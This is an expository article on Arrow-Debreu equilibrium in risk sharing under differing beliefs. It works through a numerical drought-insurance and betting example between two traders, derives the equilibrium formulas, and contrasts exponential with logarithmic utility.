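# Arrow-Debreu equilibrium in risk sharing under different beliefs, and its use as a benchmark for strategic markets

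## Risks, beliefs, securities and price-taking traders

An Arrow-Debreu equilibrium, or competitive equilibrium, is a set of prices and trades at which every trader, taking the prices as given, has the best position he can afford, and all the trades sum to zero. It is named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, who in the 1950s extended the theory of markets from ordinary goods to payments that depend on uncertain events. In risk sharing, the equilibrium describes how a farmer passes the risk of a bad harvest to an investor, or how two banks with different views of the same loans divide the possible losses. It determines both the securities they trade and the prices.

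Economists also use the Arrow-Debreu equilibrium as a benchmark for markets with so few traders that each can move prices, and they count any shortfall from the competitive outcome as waste. How far this comparison can be trusted depends on the assumptions of the competitive model. The assumption that traders hold different beliefs is awkward, because two traders who assign different probabilities to the same event cannot both be right.

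In a simple example, Anna runs an investment fund, Ben grows grain, and the uncertain event is a drought next summer.

### States, securities and prices

A state of the world describes everything about how things turn out that affects anyone's payoff. Anna and Ben face two states, drought and no drought. A trader's belief is the set of probabilities he assigns to the states. His endowment is the risky payoff he holds before trading, such as a crop that fails only in a drought.

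Arrow (1964), in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, built his markets from securities that each pay one unit of money if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists now call these Arrow securities. Any other security is a bundle of them. For example, a policy that pays Ben €50,000 in a drought is 50,000 drought securities. If traders can buy and sell an Arrow security for every state, the market is complete, meaning that they can buy any pattern of payoffs across the states.

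Someone who holds one Arrow security for each state receives exactly one euro whatever happens. If all payments fall on the same date, so that interest plays no part, this bundle must cost one euro, because any other price would allow a riskless profit. So if the drought security costs 30 cents, the no-drought security costs 70. Since the prices are positive and add up to one, they can be read as probabilities, and together these probabilities form the pricing measure, Q. The probability of drought under Q is 30 percent, even if no trader believes that is the true chance. The price of any security is its expected payoff under Q, so a contract that pays €10 in a drought and €2 otherwise costs 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = €4.40.

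Price-taking assumes that each trader treats Q as fixed, much as a shopper treats a supermarket price, and picks the position he likes best among those he can afford. He does not consider whether he could get a better price by asking for less. Doing so would hardly be worth his time in a market with thousands of traders. But when Ben is Anna's only buyer, he can influence the price, and the assumption means that he ignores this influence.

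### Attitudes to risk

How much a trader dislikes risk determines how far he will go in trading it away. The standard model in this field gives every trader exponential utility, and the easiest way to work with that is through the certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money that the trader values as highly as a risky payoff X:

U(X) = −δ log E[exp(−X/δ)]

Here E is the expectation under the trader's own belief, log is the natural logarithm, and δ is his risk tolerance, a sum of money that indicates how much risk he will accept.

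Suppose Ben's risk tolerance δ is €100,000, and he believes there is a 20 percent chance of a drought that would cost him €138,600. Since exp(1.386) ≈ 4, the expectation in the formula is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and his certainty equivalent is −100,000 × log 1.6, or about −€47,000. He would therefore pay up to €47,000 to be rid of the risk. His average loss is only €27,700, and the extra is what he would pay to avoid uncertainty. If δ were €200,000, he would pay up to about €36,500, and as δ grows further this amount falls towards the average loss.

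Adding a sure sum c to the payoff raises the certainty equivalent by c, since the factor exp(−c/δ) comes out of the expectation. Ogaku (2025), in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, calls this property cash invariance and regards it as the natural assumption where people can settle up in sure payments. Because a sure euro raises every trader's certainty equivalent by one euro, a side payment moves value from one trader to another without changing the total, and the sum of different traders' certainty equivalents is a meaningful amount of money.

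Exponential utility is unrealistic in that a trader's wealth doesn't affect their willingness to take risks. Absolute risk aversion, the usual measure of how much a person dislikes a gamble of a given size in money, equals 1/δ at every level of wealth. Arrow expected it to fall as people grow richer, according to Yaari's *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty*. The error may be tolerable for institutions whose deals are small relative to their capital, but it probably isn't for a farmer who could lose the farm.

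One more definition is needed, because beliefs and prices are both sets of probabilities and the theory has to compare them. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With two states, where Q gives the first state probability q and P gives it probability p, it is

H(Q|P) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The order matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.2 it is 0.223, and with the two values swapped it is 0.193.

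Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalent can be written in terms of relative entropy, H. U(X) is the smallest value of E_Q[X] + δH(Q|P) over all probability distributions Q, where E_Q is the expectation under Q and P is the trader's belief. The trader values a risk as if he took its average under pessimistic probabilities and then added a penalty for departing from his own belief. For Ben, the minimum occurs when Q gives drought a probability of 50 percent. His average loss is then €69,300 and the penalty is 100,000 × 0.223 = €22,300, so the difference is €47,000, as before.

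### Hedging and betting

Ben might want drought securities to hedge a crop, or, with no crop at stake, to bet on a drought because he thinks one more likely than Anna does. Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014), in *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games*, show that under exponential utility a single set of adjusted probabilities can represent both motives. To obtain it, they multiply the trader's probability for each state by exp(−E/δ), where E is now the trader's endowment in that state, and rescale the results to add up to one. The trader values every possible trade exactly as if holding no endowment and believing the adjusted probabilities.

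For the Ben who hedges, the weight on drought is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the weight on no drought is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Rescaled to sum to 100 percent, each weight is 50 percent. So a farmer with a crop to lose who thinks the chance of drought is 20 percent trades just like a speculator with no crop who thinks it is 50 percent.

| | Anna | Ben hedging | Ben betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
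| Probability he or she assigns to drought | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Endowment in a drought | 0 | −€138,600 | 0 |
| Endowment without a drought | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of drought after adjustment | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose Ben buys 10,000 drought securities from Anna at 30 cents each. He pays €3,000 and collects €10,000 if the drought comes. Anna's certainty equivalent rises by about €920 and Ben's by about €1,880. Ben's gain is the same whether he is hedging or betting.

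However, Ben's reasons for trading differ between the two cases. When he hedges, both traders agree that the securities are worth €2,000 on average. He knowingly pays €1,000 more than that, and is glad to, because the money arrives when his crop has failed. Sharing the risk with Anna makes it easier for him to bear. When he bets, he expects to make €2,000 and Anna expects to make €1,000, although the deal creates no money and exposes both of them to risk they didn't have before. Measured by certainty equivalents, the gain from trade is about €2,800 in either case, so treating the two cases differently requires a criterion other than the traders' own valuations.

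### Disagreement without private information

Anna and Ben can disagree in this model without either having private information. Suppose both have the same fifty years of rainfall records, which show ten droughts, five of them in the last decade. Anna uses the whole record and estimates the probability of drought at 20 percent. Ben thinks the climate has shifted, so he uses only the last ten years and estimates it at 50 percent. Anthropelos and Kardaras justify different beliefs on the same grounds, that traders apply different models to common information. Harris and Raviv (1993), in *Differences of Opinion Make a Horse Race*, went further and built a model of speculative trading in which people start with the same beliefs and receive the same news, but come to disagree because they interpret it differently.

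Many economists are uneasy about letting traders simply hold different beliefs. They usually assume a common prior, which means that everyone starts from the same probabilities and beliefs differ only because people have since learned different things. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that tastes are personal but resist personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each individual. A fair reply is that probabilities, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. Ben might also wonder whether Anna's choice of model should change his own probabilities slightly. The risk-sharing model takes as given the beliefs that traders hold after any such reconsideration.

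The no-trade theorem of Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, seems at first to rule out such trade. The intuition is that an offer to bet is itself evidence about the outcome. In their illustration, two people consider an even-money bet on which of two outcomes will occur. A relevant signal can take any value from 1 to 5, and its actual value is 3. The first person learns only that it is 3 or 4, and the second only that it is 2 or 3. Each calculates a two-thirds chance of winning, so they bet if they reason no further.

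But suppose they do reason further. The second person would refuse if he knew the signal was 1, because he would then probably lose. So if the first had been told "1 or 2" and found the second willing, he could conclude that the signal was 2, which is bad for him, and he would refuse too. By the same reasoning from the other end, the second would refuse if told "4 or 5". So if both are willing, the signal must be 3, where the chances are exactly even, and anyone at all averse to risk declines.

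The general theorem assumes that traders start from an allocation that is Pareto efficient under their prior beliefs, meaning that no other allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off, each judging by his own belief. It also assumes that their beliefs are what Milgrom and Stokey call concordant, meaning that, given the true state, everyone assigns the same probability to each possible signal. If risk-averse traders then receive private information, they cannot make a trade that is commonly known to be feasible and acceptable to all. If they could, they could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever the situation arose, and this agreement would have improved on the initial allocation, contradicting the assumption that it was Pareto efficient.

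Writers usually state the no-trade result for traders with a common prior, as Morris (1994) does in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* when describing the theorems he extends. Milgrom and Stokey's own version does not require one. Anna and Ben can disagree about the chance of drought and still have concordant beliefs, provided they agree on how often a given forecast precedes a drought. The theorem does not apply to them because their allocation before trading is inefficient. The deal at 30 cents shows this, since it makes both better off. This holds whether Ben is betting or hedging, even though he shares Anna's prior when he hedges.

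The theorem does apply once the two have traded to an efficient allocation. A new forecast that both interpret in the same way will then change the price of drought securities but give neither of them a reason to trade again. Milgrom and Stokey name an earlier round of trading on complete, competitive markets as a typical source of the efficient starting point.

### Where the model came from

Arrow presented his paper in Paris in May 1952, and the English version appeared in 1964. Each individual in it acts on his own subjective probabilities, so the theory allowed for different beliefs from the beginning. Arrow showed that, if individuals are averse enough to risk, competitive securities markets can achieve any efficient allocation of risk, and that with S states and C goods this takes S + C markets instead of S × C. Debreu developed the idea in 1953 (Safra 2018, *Contingent Commodities*).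 He defined a good partly by the event on which its delivery depends, so wheat in a drought and wheat in a wet year are different goods. In *Economics under Uncertainty*, reprinted in 1983, Debreu counted it an advantage that the theory made no reference to probability, and admitted that markets for such goods did not exist.

Insurance theorists studied the same problem with less abstract traders. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, considered insurers that pass risks to one another. He found a price for risk at which supply equals demand, but concluded that companies taking this price as given would not in general reach an efficient outcome and would have to negotiate. This seems to conflict with Arrow's result, in which every state has its own price. In 1968, Robert Wilson studied syndicates, groups that face a risky decision together and share the proceeds. He asked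 when a group whose members hold different probabilities can act as though it had a single utility function and a single belief. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected his main result for differing beliefs by showing that linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for such a syndicate to exist. Bühlmann (1980), in *An Economic Premium Principle*, applied the equilibrium to actuarial work by treating an insurance premium as a market price, which depends on market conditions as well as the risk insured.

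Few of these settings involve many anonymous traders. Anthropelos and Kardaras assert that the vast majority of real risk-sharing deals involve only a few participants, typically two institutions. They give no figures, but their examples are plausible enough: banks that design securities backed by their own loans, or swap a risky stream of payments for a fixed one. Ogaku points to the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members, the mutual insurers of shipowners, share losses under an agreement they renew every year.

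The competitive model's assumption of complete markets is easier to accept when there are few traders, because two institutions negotiating directly can write whatever contract they like, which comes closer to a complete market than any public exchange does. But price-taking is harder to accept, since each institution knows that the price depends on what it asks for and on the beliefs it states.

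## How the competitive equilibrium fixes prices and securities

If Anna and Ben take prices as given, their beliefs, endowments and risk tolerances fully determine their trade. Under exponential utility, there is exactly one competitive equilibrium, and two formulas give the price of every security and the amount each trader buys.

### The theorem

Anthropelos and Kardaras describe an equilibrium by a pricing measure Q* and one security C_i* for each trader i, where the star marks equilibrium values. The security is the trader's net payoff from the trade, including the price. For example, if a trader buys a security for 30 cents that pays $1 in a drought, C is 70 cents in a drought and minus 30 cents otherwise.

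In this notation, equilibrium requires that the securities sum to zero in every state and that no trader prefers another security with a price of zero or less under Q*. Each trader's security must also have a price of zero under Q*, because its payoff is net of what the trader paid.

Write δ for the sum of all the traders' risk tolerances, and λ_i = δ_i/δ for trader i's share of it. The theorem is that, for any number of traders, there is one equilibrium and no other:

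q*(s) = p_0(s)^λ_0 × p_1(s)^λ_1 × … / Z

C_i* = δ_i log(dP_i/dQ*) + δ_i H(Q*|P_i)

In the first formula, p_i(s) is the probability that trader i assigns to state s, after the adjustment for any endowment, and Z makes the prices add up to one. So the price of each Arrow security is a geometric mean of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their shares of total risk tolerance and then rescaled. In the second formula, dP_i/dQ* is the trader's probability for a state divided by its price, or a ratio of densities if there is a continuum of states. Each trader receives the most in the states he thinks are most likely relative to their price. Anthropelos and Kardaras treat the theorem as a standard result and cite earlier versions by Borch, Bühlmann and others.

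### Deriving the two formulas

Start with one trader who faces given prices q(s). Suppose he already holds some deal C and considers buying a little more of the Arrow security for state s. One more euro in that state raises his certainty equivalent at the rate

p_i(s) exp(−C(s)/δ_i) / E_i[exp(−C/δ_i)]

where E_i is the expectation under his belief. These marginal values add up to one across the states, as the prices do. If the marginal value in some state exceeds the price, he buys more. That raises his payoff there and lowers the marginal value of a further euro. He stops when marginal value equals price in every state. Taking logarithms of that equality and rearranging gives

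C(s) = δ_i log(p_i(s)/q(s)) + k_i

where k_i is the same in every state. The budget determines k_i. The deal must cost nothing, and the average of log(p_i/q) under the prices is −H(Q|P_i), by the definition of relative entropy. Hence k_i = δ_i H(Q|P_i). This is already the second formula, and it describes what the trader wants at any prices, whether or not the market clears at them.

Setting marginal value equal to price could in principle pick out something other than the best deal. Anthropelos and Kardaras rule this out by comparing the trader's choice with any rival C. The difference in certainty equivalents is

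U_i(C) − U_i(C_i*) = −δ_i log E_Q*[exp(−(C − C_i*)/δ_i)]

Because the exponential function is convex, the right-hand side is at most the expectation of C − C_i* under Q*, which is the price of C. So any security C with a price of zero or less is no better than C_i*.

Now add up the demands of all the traders. They must sum to zero in every state, and the constants k_i do not vary from state to state, so the sum of δ_i log(p_i(s)/q(s)) can't vary either. Dividing by δ gives

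log q(s) = λ_0 log p_0(s) + λ_1 log p_1(s) + … + constant

Exponentiating both sides gives the geometric mean, and the requirement that prices add up to one determines the constant. Each step has only one possible result, so the equilibrium is unique.

The argument assumes little about the states, and Anthropelos and Kardaras prove the result for an infinite number of them. But it does assume that the traders agree on which events are possible. If Anna thought a drought impossible, the geometric mean would give the drought security a price of zero, and Ben would want an unlimited amount of it.

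### The bet between Anna and Ben

Suppose that Ben has no crop and puts the chance of a drought at 60 percent, while Anna still puts it at 20 percent. Let A be the event that there is no drought. Anna gives A a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives it 0.4. We count money in units of €100,000, which is the risk tolerance of both Anna and Ben, so each tolerance is 1 and each weight is one half.

The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566 for A and √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346 for a drought. These add up to Z = 0.912, and dividing each by Z gives a price of 0.620 for a claim on A and 0.380 for a claim on a drought. The second formula gives each trader's deal. Its first term varies with the weather, and its second is a fixed amount of cash.

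| | No drought (A) | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a claim | 0.620 | 0.380 |
| Anna, random part | +0.255 | −0.641 |
| Anna, cash part | +0.086 | +0.086 |
| Anna, whole deal | +0.340 | −0.556 |
| Ben, random part | −0.439 | +0.457 |
| Ben, cash part | +0.098 | +0.098 |
| Ben, whole deal | −0.340 | +0.556 |

Differences in the last digit are due to rounding. Anna's result differs by 0.896 between the two states, so she has bought 0.896 claims on A. In euros, she pays Ben about €55,600 for 89,600 securities and collects €89,600 if there is no drought. Equivalently, Ben has bought 89,600 drought securities from her at 38 cents each.

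Anna is indifferent between the random part of her deal and no deal, because the random part has a certainty equivalent of zero. With δ = 1, the term exp(−log(p/q)) in the certainty equivalent formula is q/p. Averaging q/p under her own probabilities gives the sum of the prices, which is one, and the logarithm of one is zero. The same cancellation works for every trader and every value of δ. Since a sure sum raises the certainty equivalent by its own amount, the cash part, δ_i H(Q*|P_i), is the trader's whole gain from the market. Anna gains 0.086, or about €8,600, and Ben gains 0.098, or about €9,800. Ben gains slightly more because, in relative entropy, the prices are further from his beliefs than from hers.

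Anna's and Ben's random parts add up to −0.184 in either kind of weather. Each values his or her own random part at zero, so once both have accepted them, a certain surplus of 0.184 is left, which the cash parts divide between them. The surplus exists because each takes losses in the state he or she considers less likely.

For any number of traders the surplus is −δ log Z, which here is −2 × log 0.912 = 0.184. Z is below one whenever adjusted beliefs differ, and it appeared in statistics before it was given this meaning. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, discuss a 1984 proposal by the statistician Mike West to pool experts' probabilities by a geometric mean without rescaling it. The pooled probabilities sum to less than one when the experts disagree, and West used the shortfall to measure their disagreement.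 Pennock and Wellman suspected that the missing factor was related to opportunities to trade. The expression −δ log Z confirms this, since it converts the shortfall into the money value of those opportunities. Jouini and Napp (2007), in *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, find a related correction in markets that run over time, which acts as a discount factor proportional to the dispersion of beliefs.

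### Prices and quantities in log-odds

With two states there is a quicker way to the same numbers. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for even chances, positive above them and negative below. Pennock and Wellman show that a trader with exponential utility who can buy a claim on A at price q wants

x_i = δ_i × (log-odds of his own probability − log-odds of q)

claims. He buys if he thinks A likelier than the price implies, sells if he thinks it less likely, and trades in proportion to his risk tolerance. Setting total demand to zero makes the log-odds of the price the average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by risk tolerance. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, derives the same average. Anna's log-odds are 1.386 and Ben's are −0.405. The average is 0.490, which corresponds to a probability of 0.620.

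Substituting this price back into Anna's demand gives the size of the trade between two people:

x = δ_0δ_1/(δ_0 + δ_1) × (difference between their log-odds)

For Anna and Ben this is ½ × 1.792 = 0.896. The fraction is always smaller than the lower of the two risk tolerances, so a cautious trader limits the size of the trade however risk-tolerant the other is. Suppose Anna's tolerance rises without limit while Ben's stays at 1. The trade grows towards 1.792 claims, and the price approaches her own probability of 0.8. Ben's gain rises towards 0.335, while Anna's falls towards zero because she is trading at a price she considers nearly fair. Anthropelos and Kardaras show that, in general, an almost risk-neutral trader in a competitive market gives nearly all the gains to the other side.

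Beliefs affect the price in the same way when trading continues over many periods. *Backward stochastic difference equations on lattices with application to market equilibrium analysis* (2023) works out the case of two agents with constant risk aversion and no endowments. They take opposite positions in every period, and the less risk-averse agent's belief has more influence on the return.

Pennock and Wellman read Q* as the market's best estimate of the chance of a drought, with some justification. The price always lies between the lowest and highest individual probability, equals the common view when everyone agrees, and rises when any one trader's probability rises. Together, the traders behave like a single trader with belief Q* and a risk tolerance equal to their total. Pennock and Wellman add that the weights solve an old problem in pooling experts' opinions, which is that nobody could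 say what it meant for one expert to deserve twice the weight of another. In a market it means having twice the risk tolerance, and they compare low risk aversion to confidence in one's beliefs.

The comparison is weak, though. An investment fund may tolerate large risks because it is rich, which is not evidence that it is right about the weather. Averaging is also the wrong way to combine independent evidence. If Anna and Ben had both started from even odds and then learned different, independent facts, Bayes' rule would add their log-odds instead of averaging them. The sum is 0.981, or a probability of 73 percent, well above the price of 62 cents. Breugem's results imply that an observer who knew there were two equally risk-averse traders with such evidence could double the price's log-odds to recover the correct probability. If he took the price itself as the probability, his estimate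 would be too low.

### How endowments enter

The formulas so far have no endowments in them, because the adjusted probabilities already take care of them. To see why this works, write B_i for what trader i actually believes, E_i for his endowment and P_i for the adjusted belief, which is proportional to B_i exp(−E_i/δ_i). For any deal X,

E_B[exp(−(X + E_i)/δ_i)] = E_B[exp(−E_i/δ_i)] × E_P[exp(−X/δ_i)]

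where the subscripts B and P show which probabilities the expectation uses. Taking −δ_i times the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum. The first term is the certainty equivalent of the endowment alone, which the deal does not affect, and the second is that of the deal under P_i. The only requirement is that the endowment has a finite certainty equivalent to begin with, which excludes some risks with extreme losses.

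Putting the adjusted beliefs into the theorem separates the two motives for trade. Let W be the sum of all endowments and let B̄ be the geometric mean of the actual beliefs, with the usual weights. The pricing measure is then proportional to B̄ exp(−W/δ), and after trading each person holds

E_i + C_i* = λ_i W + δ_i log(dB_i/dB̄) + a constant

The first term on the right is a fixed share of everyone's combined risk. The second is a bet on the trader's disagreement with the pooled opinion. The trader's own endowment affects the right-hand side only through the total and the constant.

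For the bet above, W is zero, so only the second term remains. If Ben instead has a crop and agrees with Anna that the chance of drought is 20 percent, only the first remains. If he has the crop and also believes the chance of drought is 60 percent, his trade is the sum of the two terms. He buys 69,300 drought securities to share the crop risk, a figure derived in the next part, and 89,600 to bet, making 158,900 in all. This more than covers his possible crop loss, so a drought would leave him €20,300 better off than a good summer would. The prices do not add up in the same way. The drought security costs 33 cents when he only hedges, 38 when he only bets, and 55 when he does both.

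### Common beliefs and fixed shares

When everybody holds the same belief, the betting term vanishes and the equilibrium reduces to a rule that actuaries have long known. Each trader bears the fraction λ_i of the total risk, and the deal that gets him there is

C_i* = λ_i W − E_i − E_Q*[λ_i W − E_i]

He hands over his own endowment, takes back his share of the total, and pays or receives the difference in value at market prices.

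In Ben's case W is a loss of €138,600 in a drought. Total risk tolerance is €200,000, so the adjustment factor for the drought state is exp(0.693) = 2. The weights are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for drought and 0.8 for no drought, so the drought security costs 0.4/1.2, or 33.3 cents. Ben pays €23,100 for 69,300 securities, enough to cover half his loss. Anna, who had nothing to do with farming, now bears that half. She gains about €4,900 and Ben about €5,700.

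Both of them think a drought security has a one in five chance of paying out, yet it costs a third of a euro. The difference is a premium for the risk they can't remove by trading with each other. The premium would disappear if Anna owned a business that earned €138,600 more in a drought, because their combined total would then be the same in any weather. The security would cost 20 cents, and they would trade away all their risk.

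Bühlmann used this common-belief case to derive a practical rule for when a reinsurer with no risks of its own should join a market. It should join if it would profit from taking over a risk at the market premium. For small risks, this means it should have at least as much risk tolerance as the market already contains. Anna is a borderline case because her tolerance equals Ben's. At 33.3 cents, the premium for his entire crop would be €46,200. Carrying the entire risk is equivalent to a sure loss of €47,000 for her, so she would be about €800 worse off.

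But the rule is stricter than the equilibrium requires. A price-taking newcomer chooses how much of the risk to accept, and Anna accepts only half. Her gain is δ_i H(Q*|P_i), which is positive whenever the price differs from her belief, whatever her risk tolerance. Bühlmann's condition matters to a reinsurer that must take a whole contract or none.

Because the shares are fixed, the traders also do not need most Arrow securities. However many states there are, each trader only needs to be able to sell fractions of his own endowment. The sharing rule does not require every property of exponential utility. *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) derives it for two parties who use the same underlying risk measure, scaled to their different risk tolerances. The optimal transfer from one party to the other is a fraction of the risk equal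 to the recipient's share of their combined tolerance.

Anthropelos, Kardaras and Vichos (2017), in *Effective risk aversion in thin risk-sharing markets*, study traders who can't sell their endowments. They use the same utility function and common beliefs, with normally distributed payoffs, but start from a fixed list of tradeable securities that may not match the risks traders hold. Their competitive equilibrium is the price at which the traders' true demand functions sum to zero. Each trader can then share only the part of his risk that those securities track. For example, a farmer who can trade a regional rainfall index but not his own harvest would still bear any loss that the index doesn't track.

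### Trading as risk aversion disappears

If Anna's and Ben's risk tolerances both grow tenfold, the number of claims in their bet also grows tenfold, because it is proportional to δ_0δ_1/(δ_0 + δ_1). Their log-odds and the price stay the same. The crop insurance also stays the same, because it depends only on the endowments and on each trader's share of total tolerance, which remains one half. The table compares the case where Ben has a crop and agrees with Anna to the case where he has no crop and disagrees with her.

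| Risk tolerance of each trader | Ben hedging: drought securities bought | Price | Total gain | Ben betting: drought securities bought | Price | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 69,300 | 33 cents | €10,500 | 89,600 | 38 cents | €18,400 |
| €1,000,000 | 69,300 | 21 cents | €800 | 896,000 | 38 cents | €184,000 |

As both traders approach risk neutrality, the benefit of sharing a given crop risk shrinks to zero, while the bet and its measured benefit grow without limit. If they were fully risk-neutral and still disagreed, there would be no equilibrium, because each would want an infinite position at any price other than his or her own probability.

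This is consistent with the earlier finding that a farmer with a crop trades like a speculator with a different belief, because that equivalence holds at a given risk tolerance. As the farmer's risk tolerance δ_i rises, the factor exp(−E_i/δ_i) moves towards one and his adjusted belief approaches his actual one, whereas a speculator's disagreement does not shrink.

Anthropelos and Kardaras encounter the problem when they study two traders who both approach risk neutrality. To keep the traded securities finite, they assume that the logarithms of the traders' probability ratios shrink in proportion to 1/δ_i. For endowments under common beliefs, the adjustment already produces this shrinkage if the endowments are bounded. For genuine differences of opinion, the assumption is strong because it requires people to come closer to agreement just because they mind risk less.

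Unlimited bets also require unlimited credit. At a tolerance of €1 million, Anna owes Ben about €556,000 net if the drought comes, and the model doesn't require her to have the money. Pennock and Wellman deliberately put no budgets on their traders and relied on risk aversion alone to keep the bets finite, because an older scheme with fixed budgets had produced odd results. In that scheme, when two bettors had equal means, the one with the more even probabilities determined the outcome. In practice, a bank would ask Anna for collateral long before risk aversion stopped her.

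### Betting on a normally distributed quantity

Agents can disagree about a quantity as well as about a yes-or-no event. Let X be next summer's rainfall, measured from its historical average in standard deviations. Anna and Ben both believe that X is normally distributed with variance one, but Anna puts the mean at β and Ben puts it at −β. Both have a risk tolerance of 1, and neither has an endowment. Anthropelos and Kardaras use this case as an example.

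The geometric mean of the two densities is proportional to

exp(−(x − β)²/4 − (x + β)²/4) = exp(−x²/2 − β²/2)

The cross terms cancel, so Q* is the normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, halfway between the two beliefs. The logarithm of Anna's density divided by this one is βx − β²/2, and the relative entropy H(Q*|P_0) is β²/2. When the second formula adds them, the constants cancel:

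C_0* = βX

Anna and Ben trade a contract with no upfront payment. It pays Anna in proportion to rainfall above the average, and Ben in proportion to any shortfall. Ben's side of the contract is −βX. Each gains β²/2, for a total of β².

The certainty equivalent of a normal payoff is its mean minus its variance divided by 2δ. Under Anna's belief, βX has a mean of β² and a variance of β², so her gain is β² − β²/2. She expects to win β², but the risk reduces its value to her by half. Ben makes the same calculation for his side.

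One contract was enough here, despite the infinite number of states. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) gives a more general result for beliefs in an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal and in which a few parameters enter the logarithm of the density linearly. In equilibrium, the market's parameters are the averages of the traders' parameters, weighted by risk tolerance. If all the variances are equal, the market's mean is the weighted average of the traders' means. If they differ, the parameters to average are the precision, which is one over the variance, and the mean multiplied by the precision. A trader who is very sure of his forecast then moves the market's mean more than an equally risk-tolerant trader who is unsure. The contract must also pay according to the square of X as well as X itself, because the traders now disagree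 about how variable rainfall is.

The gain of β²/2 quadruples when the distance between the two beliefs doubles. At β = 1 Anna and Ben each gain €50,000 by their own reckoning, and at β = 3 each gains €450,000. The payments between them also grow, and have no upper or lower bound. At β = 3, Anna would have to pay Ben €600,000, six times her risk tolerance, if the summer were two standard deviations drier than average.

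## What changes when preferences are not exponential

Giving Anna an extra million euros would change nothing in the market described so far, because under exponential utility her wealth has no effect on the risks she takes. Most people's wealth does affect the risks they take, and it then also affects prices, and the market can have several equilibria. With some of the risk measures that banks use, the market has no equilibrium.

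### Borch's condition and the choice of weights

For risk-averse traders who maximise expected utility, the efficient allocations are those that maximise a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities. Moving one euro from Ben to Anna in state s raises this sum by Anna's weight times her probability times her marginal utility, and lowers it by the same product for Ben. At the maximum no such transfer helps, so the products are equal in every state:

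w_i × p_i(s) × u_i′(x_i(s)) = μ(s)

Here w_i is trader i's weight, x_i(s) is his wealth in state s after trading, u_i′ is his marginal utility (the value to him of one more euro), and μ(s) is the same for every trader. The belief p_i needs no adjustment for the endowment, because x_i already includes it. Economists call the case with common beliefs Borch's rule. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, state the condition for members whose beliefs differ.

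Only the ratios between the weights matter, so m traders have an (m − 1)-dimensional family of efficient allocations. Under exponential utility, these allocations differ only in side payments, because changing a weight shifts a trader's wealth by the same amount in every state and leaves the bets and the insurance unchanged. Ogaku assumes cash invariance and can therefore find the efficient allocations by maximising the unweighted sum of certainty equivalents. Under most other utility functions, changing the weights also changes who bears which risk.

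In a competitive equilibrium, wealth determines the weights. A price-taking trader buys claims until the ratio of p_i(s)u_i′(x_i(s)) to the price q(s) is the same in every state. This ratio, κ_i, is the value to him of one more euro to spend. So p_i(s)u_i′(x_i(s)) = κ_i q(s), which is Borch's condition with weights 1/κ_i and the price in place of μ. The equilibrium is therefore efficient, and a trader has a high weight if an extra euro is worth little to him, as it is when he is rich.

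Borch, in *Problems in the economic theory of insurance*, states that equilibrium prices and each person's budget together determine a single efficient allocation, which is true only if the equilibrium is unique. Aase, in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate*, gives sufficient conditions for uniqueness and proves that the equilibrium is Pareto efficient, in contrast to Borch's 1962 conclusion about price-taking insurers.

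### The bet with logarithmic utility

Suppose Anna and Ben have logarithmic utility and start with €100,000 each, or 1 in the units used before. Neither has a crop, so their combined wealth is certain. Anna again believes the probability of no drought (event A) is 0.8, and Ben believes it is 0.4. At this wealth, their absolute risk aversion is the same as in the exponential version of the bet.

The marginal utility of log x is 1/x, so a trader with wealth W_i chooses

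x_i(s) = p_i(s) × W_i / q(s)

The fraction of her wealth she spends on each state equals the probability she assigns to it. Total wealth is 2 in both states, so the market clears when q(A) = (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. This price is the wealth-weighted arithmetic mean of the beliefs, instead of the geometric mean that gave 0.62.

Anna ends up with 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 if there is no drought and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 if there is. Ben ends up with 0.67 and 1.5. Borch's condition holds with equal weights, since 0.8/1.33 and 0.4/0.67 are both 0.6, and 0.2/0.5 and 0.6/1.5 are both 0.4. Unlike traders with exponential preferences, neither can end up in debt, because their marginal utility rises without limit as wealth approaches zero.

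If Ben gives Anna €50,000 before they trade, the price, the trade and the total gain stay the same under exponential utility. Under logarithmic utility all three change, because the richer trader has more influence on the price and the poorer one can't afford to bet as much.

| | Exponential | Logarithmic, €100,000 each | Logarithmic, Anna €150,000 and Ben €50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a claim on A | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
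| Claims Anna buys | 89,600 | 83,300 | 71,400 |
| Total gain in certainty equivalents | €18,400 | €18,000 | €14,500 |

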